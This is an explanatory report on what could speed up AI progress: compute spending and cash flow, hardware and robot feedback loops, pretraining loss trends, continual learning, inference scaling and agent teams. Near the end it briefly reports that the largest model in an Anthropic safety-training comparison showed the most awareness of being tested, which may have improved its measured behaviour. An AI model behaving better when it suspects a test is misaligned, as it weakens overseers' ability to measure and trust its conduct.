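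Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reports that Anthropic has agreed to spend about $895 billion over the next two decades, nearly all of it on computing and infrastructure. That is about 13 years of revenue at its third-quarter rate. In October, when the filing listed $630 billion of computing contracts, Tully found that Anthropic could not cancel contracts making up about 70% of that value. By June, Anthropic's customers had made firm commitments of only about $10.8 billion, and many can leave with little or no notice.

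The loop can therefore run on expected revenue years before the actual revenue arrives, but this can also make a slowdown worse. If customers spent less than expected, Anthropic would still have to pay for most of the chips. It could use some of them for research instead, but it would have less money for staff, data and the next round of chips. Kahn notes that Anthropic is trying to reduce this risk by offering discounts to customers who sign multi-year contracts with a minimum spend.

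The cloud companies that build most of the data centres are also spending ahead of their income. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, calculates that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta invested more than $210 billion in the third quarter, 84% more than a year earlier. In June, Epoch AI calculated that investment by these four and Oracle was growing by about 70% a year, while the cash from their businesses was growing by 23%. On those trends, investment would overtake cash around the third quarter of 2026.

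That is roughly what happened. According to the Chinese business news outlet Yicai, Amazon spent $33.5 billion more cash than it took in that quarter, Alphabet (Google's parent company) $9.1 billion more and Meta $2.1 billion more, while Microsoft had $18.6 billion left over. The four companies' combined shortfall of $26 billion was only about an eighth of what they invested, so older businesses such as advertising and online shopping still paid for most of the investment. A $5.2 billion EU fine paid by Alphabet also contributed to the shortfall.

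Companies are starting to fill the gap with outside money. Alphabet raised $85 billion by selling shares and Amazon sold bonds, according to The Decoder's *Hyperscalers may soon be unable to fund their AI buildout*. The credit-rating company S&P expects the cash flow of six large builders, including SpaceX and Oracle, to recover only by 2029, so investors will have to keep believing in AI for several more years.

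### How fast is computing power growing?

Epoch AI estimates that the computing capacity the world adds each quarter has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling about every nine months. In 2023 it grew about sixfold. Growth may be slowing further, but the evidence isn't statistically significant and may only reflect a gap before Nvidia's newest chips went on sale.

Part of this growth comes from higher spending and part from getting more computing power per dollar. Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* puts investment by the big cloud companies at $241 billion in 2024 and $777 billion in 2026, growth of about 1.8-fold a year. If new capacity grew 2.5-fold a year, each dollar bought roughly 1.4 times as much computing power as the year before. This estimate is rough because the spending includes buildings and some equipment unrelated to AI.

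The forecasts in Vanguard's chart show AI spending leveling off at $1.1 trillion to $1.2 trillion a year from 2027 to 2030. If spending stopped growing and chips kept improving at the same rate, new capacity would take about two years to double instead of nine months. But forecasts have been too low before. The Next Web (2026) reports that analysts' estimate for 2026 rose from about $485 billion in January to about $730 billion in July.

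Money also can't produce chips immediately. One AI company can get more chips by outbidding another, but the industry as a whole has to wait for factories to make them. Anthropic's accounts suggest that supply is already tight. In the third quarter it spent $5.0 billion on computing power rented at short notice, which adds no more capability than computing power from long contracts but which Anthropic said "currently costs significantly more".

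Electricity is another limit. By January 2026 the world's AI chips had as much computing power as 15 million Nvidia H100s, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. They needed more than 10 gigawatts, about twice as much as New York City uses. In July Epoch AI's *AI data centers* compared AI's electricity consumption with New York state's. If capacity keeps growing at its present rate, the industry will need about 18 times as much new electricity supply in five years as it does this year, even if new chips become 40% more energy-efficient each year.

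Data centres also need land, grid connections and permission to build. Residents who worry about noise, water or their electricity bills can delay a site for years or stop it. Microsoft had the money to invest more in 2026, but it recently cut its planned investment by $5 billion, to $170 billion, because other companies were late delivering its capacity.

These obstacles haven't yet stopped companies from building bigger sites. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of the largest data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

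### Using AI to design better chips

Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that AI progress could accelerate through hardware even if software improvements alone were too weak to accelerate it. It describes two hardware loops. In the first, AI does the research and design work of companies such as Nvidia, which designs chips, TSMC, which manufactures them, and ASML, which makes the machines that print them. The improved chips run better AI, which then designs the next chips.

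As with software, progress accelerates if doubling the research effort more than doubles the result. Chip progress has easily met this condition in the past. 80,000 Hours notes that between 1971 and 2011, investment in semiconductors rose 18-fold while the computing power of a chip rose a million-fold. That is about four doublings of investment and twenty of computing power, or nearly five doublings of computing power for each doubling of investment. For AI software, Forethought cites an estimate of only 1.2 doublings, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6.

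Forethought expects the figure for chips to be lower in future because AI would supply only the thinking, while the historical investment also paid for laboratories and equipment, and because chips are getting closer to physical limits. It thinks present methods allow roughly another hundredfold improvement, and entirely new methods might allow a million-fold. It still gives this loop a 65% chance of being strong enough to accelerate by itself.

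Each round of chip improvement involves a delay of many months, compared with about three months for training a new model. Manufacturers can often start printing a new chip design straight away, but a better printing machine helps only after ASML has built it and a factory has installed it. Automating chip research will also take longer than automating AI research, because chip engineers pass on much of their knowledge in person, AI companies don't employ most of them, and testing a new material requires a physical experiment.

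AI already does some chip design. Google has used a system called AlphaChip to arrange the components on several generations of its AI chips. In 2025 it said that another system, AlphaEvolve, had found a way to simplify a circuit in a forthcoming chip. Each system improved a single step in a long process that people still run, so these are early signs of a feedback loop between AI and chips, but they don't show how strong it would be.

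### Using robots to make more chips

In the second hardware loop, AI and robots do all the work of producing chips, from mining the raw materials to building and running the factories. This loop has the longest delay because a new chip factory takes years to build, but Forethought considers it the most likely to accelerate. Twice as many robots can build twice as many factories and robots, and if they also find even slightly better ways to build, output more than doubles.

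The table gives Forethought's estimates, which it calls very rough. The last column shows how much each loop could multiply the computing power available for AI, counting better software as extra computing power.

| Loop | Main delay | Chance it accelerates alone | Chance with the loops above it | Room to grow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | About 3 months | 50% | – | Trillion-fold |
| Chip design | Many months | 65% | 75% | Million-fold |
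| Chip production | Years | 80% | 90% | 100,000-fold |

The limit on chip production assumes that the energy comes from Earth. Capturing all the sun's energy in space would allow another billion-fold.

These percentages are conditional on AI already being able to do all the work in question, and they exclude regulation, war and other human obstacles. A 90% chance that fully automated production would accelerate doesn't mean that anyone is likely to automate it soon. Forethought also concedes that raw materials could become harder to extract, although in the past new technology has more than made up for this.

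These delays strongly affect how an acceleration would unfold. In one of Forethought's scenarios, software improves rapidly until the gains equal a thousandfold increase in computing power, then slows down, and further progress is limited by chips. In another, improvements in software and chip design aren't enough to accelerate progress, so AI improves at about its 2020 to 2024 pace while robots slowly expand production, and speeds up only later. In the fastest scenario, software improves a million-fold or more within months, and the resulting AI finds ways to build chip factories much more quickly.

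### Does ordinary work matter more than research?

Some researchers think the focus on automated AI research is a mistake. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argued in a 2025 essay for Epoch AI that most of AI's economic value will come from automating ordinary work. Research explains only part of economic growth, and investment in more equipment explains much of the rest. They also thought that an AI able to replace researchers completely would need such a wide range of skills that it could do many other jobs too. AI would therefore spread through the economy before it fully automated research.

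On this view, the slower loops are the important ones. An AI that does accounts, sells insurance and runs warehouses earns the money for more chips and eventually helps to make them, whereas one that only does research is limited to the chips its company already owns. 80,000 Hours says that people who hold this view, many of them economists, expect AI progress and economic growth to speed up gradually over 5 to 20 years.

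The best reply is that research can matter far more than its share of the economy suggests, because AI research produces the system that would automate everything else. Cunningham and colleagues point out that the software loop needs only the abilities that are useful for AI research, so it could accelerate inside one company while the wider economy hardly changed. 80,000 Hours describes a possible scenario in which ten million digital researchers in a data centre become 300 million smarter-than-human AI workers in less than a year. The company then puts them to work on chips, robots and ordinary jobs. Broad automation would still be worth more money, but it would result from automated research.

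This reply assumes that the software loop can keep going without many more chips, and that abilities that help with AI research carry over to other work. Nobody has established either assumption. Cunningham and colleagues warn that these abilities might not carry over if other kinds of work need data that AI companies don't have.

Recent evidence offers some support for each side. METR found that Anthropic's pace of progress had roughly doubled without faster growth in training compute, which suggests that research can speed up before the economy does. But ordinary businesses' use of Anthropic's models helped pay for its research, so automated research already relies on broad use to some extent, even if that later changes.

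### How quickly could robots build more robots?

Without robots, adding more AI would eventually stop being worthwhile. 80,000 Hours imagines a world where everyone already has the equivalent of a hundred PhDs checking every small decision, so another chip would earn less than it cost to make. Robots would extend the loop by letting AI do physical work, including building more robots.

Labour normally limits economic growth because a company can buy a second factory but can't manufacture the people to work in it. Robots would remove that limit. Suppose 1,000 robots can build 500 more in a year, while 200 wear out. The fleet grows by 30% to 1,300, and if nothing else runs short, it reaches almost 14,000 after ten years. In Epoch AI's economic modelling, the whole economy also grows by about 30% a year if a general-purpose robot costs less than $10,000. At that rate, the economy would double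 about every two and a half years, compared with every 23 years at 3% growth.

The first robots could arrive fairly quickly once the technology worked. Car factories make about 90 million cars a year, and 80,000 Hours thinks converting these factories might yield between 100 million and a billion human-sized robots a year. But the robots would also need chips, so at first they would compete with data centres for the chip supply.

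Nobody knows how fast the loop could eventually run. That depends on how long it takes to build a complete set of mines, power stations, chip factories and robot factories. Both Forethought and 80,000 Hours mention fruit flies, which can copy their brains and bodies within days or weeks. Flies show that fast copying is physically possible, but they are a poor guide to how fast industry could copy itself. A fly lives on food that other organisms have already made, whereas a chip factory needs very pure materials and some of the most complicated machines in the world. Forethought also acknowledges that a fly's brain can't run different kinds of software as a chip can.

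The early rounds would probably be slow. Robotics has advanced more slowly than many other areas of AI, and even excellent robots would be held up by any step they can't or aren't allowed to do. Suppose a new factory takes three years, including two years to get permits and a grid connection. Robots that build twice as fast would only cut the total to two and a half years. Forethought therefore thinks that countries with strong industry and permissive rules, such as China and the Gulf states, could play a much larger part in this stage than in a software explosion, which would probably begin in the United States.

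## Which single advances could speed up progress without a feedback loop?

AI progress can also speed up when somebody finds a better way to do one thing. The researchers who invented the transformer in 2017 didn't need customers' data, automated assistants or robots to do it. Four advances could speed up progress in a similar way over the next few years: better pretraining, a working method of continual learning, more computation on each task, and large teams of agents.

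### A jump or a faster pace?

Suppose a company's models score 100 on some scale and gain 10 points a year. One discovery might add 10 points once, while another might raise the yearly gain to 15.

| Years from now | Neither discovery | One-time jump | Faster pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 110 | 100 |
| 1 | 110 | 120 | 115 |
| 2 | 120 | 130 | 130 |
| 5 | 150 | 160 | 175 |
| 10 | 200 | 210 | 250 |

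After the jump, the company stays one year ahead. The faster pace helps less at first but far more later.

A jump and a steeper slope are hard to tell apart early on, because a jump rarely happens all at once. If the company needs a year to build the first discovery into its models, its score rises by 20 points that year, and progress seems to have doubled. The following year it rises by 10 again. The two can also happen together. dprkay, for example, reads Anthropic's scores as a jump followed by a steeper slope.

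### Better pretraining

Developers can measure pretraining by how well the model predicts text it has never seen. Raschka (2026) explains the calculation in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* with the sentence "I really like chocolate". After the first three words, the model assigns some probability to "chocolate". Developers take the negative natural logarithm of that probability, do the same for every other fragment in the test, and average the results to get the prediction loss. Lower is better. A probability of 50% gives a loss of 0.69, and 25% gives 1.39.

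OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), published the company's models' losses on a fixed set of its own code in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), gives 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 0.732 for a model OpenAI hasn't released. At these losses, GPT-4 typically gave the correct next fragment of code a probability of about 40%, and Astra gives it about 47%. This difference compounds, so Astra typically gives the correct next ten fragments more than four times the probability that GPT-4 did.

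Most of that improvement came in 2026. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the pretraining loss figures for OpenAI's models. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, which is 7.1 times as fast.

This could still be a jump. *gw's Shortform* (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then fixed the problem. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a model code-named Spud, from about March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. OpenAI also had more computing power available. Latent Space calls GPT-6 Astra the first model from Stargate, OpenAI's huge data-centre project. If gw is right, comparing 2026 with the years when OpenAI was stuck is misleading. The fall averages about 0.04 a year over the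 whole period since GPT-4, roughly twice the old pace and a quarter of the new one.

Anthropic's figures support gw. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, responded to Pachocki with Anthropic's record. The levels aren't comparable with OpenAI's, but the changes in pace are informative. From Claude 1 in March 2023 to Mythos Preview in April 2026, loss fell from 0.313 to 0.250, or about 0.020 a year. By November, Anthropic's best released model had reached 0.237, which is almost the same pace, and its best internal model had reached 0.225. If the internal model is included, the pace has roughly doubled since April, though this overstates the recent pace because it counts a model before its release. A doubling would still be important, but it is much smaller than a sevenfold increase.

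The way OpenAI measured progress may partly explain the 2026 bend in its curve. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Toby Ord suspects the curve's shape is an artefact, but Mowshowitz doubts it. OpenAI acknowledges that its test set is small. It also changed how it splits text into fragments between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and may not have corrected for this. Larger fragments are harder to predict, so the old pace could look slower than it was. But this change came two years before the bend, too early to explain it.

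### What lower loss is worth

Prediction loss leaves out everything a model learns after pretraining. The table shows 机器之心's figures for OpenAI's models, with capability scored on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index.

| Model | Prediction loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |

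Between GPT-4o and o3, the score rose by 22 points while loss hardly changed. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning. From o3 to GPT-6.2 Astra, loss fell by 0.141 and the score rose by 27 points, and more reinforcement learning contributed to that gain too. 机器之心 notes that METR also found that gains in capability scores had not sped up nearly as much as the fall in loss. Loss falling seven times faster therefore doesn't mean that the models' capabilities improve seven times faster.

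Pretraining could still improve a good deal. Pachocki expects more transformative abilities at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70, and thinks a burst of fundamental advances in pretraining is conceivable as soon as 2027. OpenAI would get from its November internal model to that range in about three or four months at the recent pace, or one and a half to two and a half years at the old pace. If it gets there by spring 2027, it will be much harder to dismiss the recent speedup as catching up.

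A slower fall in loss would be harder to interpret, because the companies may choose to slow down. Pachocki published the record to propose shared limits based on loss, and Anthropic has postponed pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks. But a limit on pretraining alone would leave the other routes to progress open. Ivanov estimates in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* that, among models anyone can download, capability at a given loss rises 52% as fast as the capability of the best models. If the same is true of the leading companies' models, holding loss constant would at most halve the speed of progress.

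### Better methods or more computing power?

Kaplan says that most of the recent growth in capability has come from better algorithms. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10^26 arithmetic operations each. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act use that number as their threshold for a frontier model. Another Anthropic co-founder, Sam McCandlish, says progress could speed up without much larger training runs as AI does more research on algorithms, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

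backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, points out that the figure includes reinforcement learning, which makes it more impressive. But the claim covers only "most" models, and Vladimir Nesov replies there that the largest ones, Mythos and Fable, could have used more. Nesov guesses that the new methods of 2026 are worth about as much as tripling computing power. Kaplan calls computing power perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because companies need it for experiments, artificial data and reinforcement learning as well as for the final training run.

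Some algorithms also help more in larger training runs. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates this with invented numbers. A design called mixture of experts, which uses only part of the network for each fragment of text, might save 10% in a small training run but make a large one four times as efficient. Researchers who credit the full fourfold gain to the design overstate its contribution, because part of the gain comes from having enough chips to train at that scale.

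Suppose a company trains a model in 2026 with 3 × 10^25 operations, and its 2025 methods would have needed 10^26 to match it. The new methods look about 3.3 times as efficient. At the 2025 scale of 10^25 operations, they might match only what the old ones would achieve with 2.5 × 10^25, a gain of 2.5 times. Davidson thinks the bias from measuring at the larger scale is small if companies measure their progress every few months, as they probably do. So Kaplan's account seems broadly right for individual models, but that doesn't mean the same progress would have happened with far fewer chips.

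### Continual learning as a sudden advance

A new method of continual learning would have many users from the first day, because customers have already connected agents to their email, records and software. An invoice agent that handled 300 disputes a month for each of 1,000 wholesalers would have 10,000 disputes a day to learn from. Its supplier may also have years of old records it could learn from.

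Part of this gain would be a one-time jump. If a supplier now retrains its model every three months, the average delay before anyone benefits from a lesson is about six weeks. Daily learning would remove that delay, putting the supplier roughly six weeks ahead. A lasting rise in the rate of improvement would also require something like a model that learned twice as much from each dispute.

People at the leading laboratories disagree about how close this is. Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, agreed with Patel in 2025 that it was a major bottleneck. Anthropic's Dario Amodei said in August 2025 that it might be easier than it seems. His colleague Sholto Douglas predicted that someone would solve it "in a satisfying way" in 2026, according to Transformer. His prediction looks too optimistic, since Patel still listed missing learning abilities among AI's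 main weaknesses in November 2026.

Google has published two of the more ambitious designs. One of them, Titans, attaches a small memory network to a larger frozen model. When something surprising happens, the small network changes its own weights. An invoice agent built this way might learn about second vans after one unexpected stock check. But surprising events aren't always important, so the agent might just as easily remember that a customer writes only in capital letters.

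Google's other design, Nested Learning, gives a model fast weights that change immediately and slow weights that protect older knowledge. Google's test model, HOPE, beat standard transformers on several benchmarks. But it had at most 1.3 billion weights, and Google didn't test whether it could pick up new skills in real settings. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told the publication Transformer that Nested Learning probably just makes a model forget a little less.

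Liu also described what remains unsolved. People still prepare the data for these systems and design the rules for which part to update, whereas a worker has to notice for herself that the stock check matters, decide what it teaches her and change her habits without forgetting how to do the rest of the job. When several parts of a system learn at once, it is hard to tell which one caused a mistake. There is some evidence that larger language models forget more, so a method that works on a small model may not work on a large one. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, guesses that the field is three to five big papers away.

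### More computation on each task

A model can spend longer on a problem by writing out more reasoning before it answers, or by making several attempts and keeping the best. OpenAI sells this as a product. According to The Transcript Desk's *OpenAI's Yann Dubois*, GPT-5.5 Pro uses more computation than GPT-5.5 Thinking, which makes its answers slower but more likely to be correct.

Making many attempts can greatly increase the chance of success when a computer can check the results. If one attempt succeeds 30% of the time and attempts are independent, at least one of ten succeeds 97% of the time. Even a one in a thousand chance becomes 63% over a thousand attempts. At $10 an attempt, that costs $10,000, which is worth paying to prove a famous theorem but not to settle a £60 invoice dispute.

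Without a reliable check, extra attempts may not help. Suppose 30% of a model's answers are right, 40% share the same mistake, and the rest are wrong in different ways. With enough attempts, choosing the most common answer will almost certainly select the shared mistake. Longer reasoning helps if it exposes the mistake, but it can also build on it.

It is difficult to say how much recent progress came from this source. The speed-up that Epoch AI linked to reasoning models began when companies started using more computation per answer, but they were also expanding reinforcement learning in the same months. The one measure without a speed-up came from WeirdML V2, a coding test that allows five submissions and no outside tools. This could be because models now depend on extra attempts and tools, though Epoch AI suggests that developers may not have trained for such a restricted test.

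METR has proposed that models also differ in how well they use additional text. This could explain why OpenAI's loss bent so sharply when its capability scores didn't, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). METR calls this a hypothesis and gave the note presenting it less review than its usual research.

Cost limits how far companies can push this. *METR Time Horizons* reports that for recent models, the length of task they can complete, measured in human working time, has doubled about every three and a half months, which is about tenfold a year. If the cost of an attempt also rises tenfold a year, AI's cost relative to a person's stays the same. If it rises twentyfold a year, an AI that starts at a tenth of a person's cost will be as expensive as the person in a little over three years. A comment on Redwood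 Research's *Most recent progress probably isn't from unsustainable inference scaling* proposes checking how AI's cost relative to a person's is changing. The post itself is fairly optimistic. Ord is more worried, and has argued that some models already cost nearly as much per hour as people do.

Companies therefore seem able to repeat the jump from spending more per task only while customers will pay for it. But better pretraining can make the same budget go further. OpenAI found that as loss falls, models can complete more tasks without writing out their reasoning.

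### Teams of agents

In a typical team, a lead agent splits up a job, gives each piece to a different agent and combines the results. Each agent sees only the material for its own piece, so it has less to get confused by, and the agents can work at the same time. If the wholesaler wants to search 10,000 old disputes for missed second deliveries, 100 agents can take 100 disputes each and finish about 100 times faster than one agent could.

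Few jobs can be split entirely into parts that agents can work on at the same time. If a fifth of the work has to be done in sequence, 100 agents finish only 4.8 times as fast as one, and adding more can never make them more than five times as fast. Mistakes also accumulate across the parts, and copies of one model are poor at catching one another's errors because they tend to misread instructions in the same way.

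The programmer Simon Willison (2026) quotes a review by the developer Theo Browne, who found that GPT-6.2 Astra could start many agents and manage them fairly well. But when Browne asked for a new level for the game *Outer Wilds*, the work stopped after two hours, pending his decision on which of two obscurely named video files one agent should write to. Browne had no way of knowing. A human manager would normally settle such a question without asking the client.

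This is one user's experience, and there is much less evidence for teams than for the other three advances. Clay's account agents, with another agent summarising their updates each morning, show that a simple division of work can be useful, but not what a team adds beyond its extra computing power. A fair test would give one agent and a team of 100 the same total computing power, then compare their results on jobs whose parts depend on one another. If the team did better only on jobs like searching old disputes, its main benefit would be speed. If it also did better at designing a product, adding chips could provide something closer to the work of a whole department.

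### Which advances would help AI learn from its work?

Continual learning would help most directly, and could also change a company's feedback loop from one in which growth slows to one in which it accelerates. In the earlier model of learning curves, suppose customers respond strongly to fewer errors (*a* = 4) but the agent learns slowly (*b* = 0.15). Then *ab* is 0.6 and growth slows. A method that doubled *b* would let the agent halve its errors with ten times the experience instead of a hundred times. It would also raise *ab* to 1.2, so growth would accelerate until there was no more work for the agent to do.

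Better pretraining might have a weaker version of this effect, if stronger models learn more from each correction. Anthropic has some early evidence from safety training, where four models went through the same later training and misbehavior scores fell from 3.19 for the smallest to 2.67 for the largest. But the largest model also showed the most awareness of being tested, which may have improved its behavior. The scores also don't measure learning from live work.

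Extra computation can let an agent compare several attempts at the same task, which a real workplace can't. An agent that gets one chance to answer the bakery could later make seven more attempts on a copy of the case, as in the experiment with simulated users, and learn from the best attempt, provided there is a way to tell which one that is.

Teams of agents would produce many more records, but those records could be harder to learn from. If 12 agents help to write a reply and the bakery rejects it, the developers have only one complaint from which to work out which agents caused the problem.
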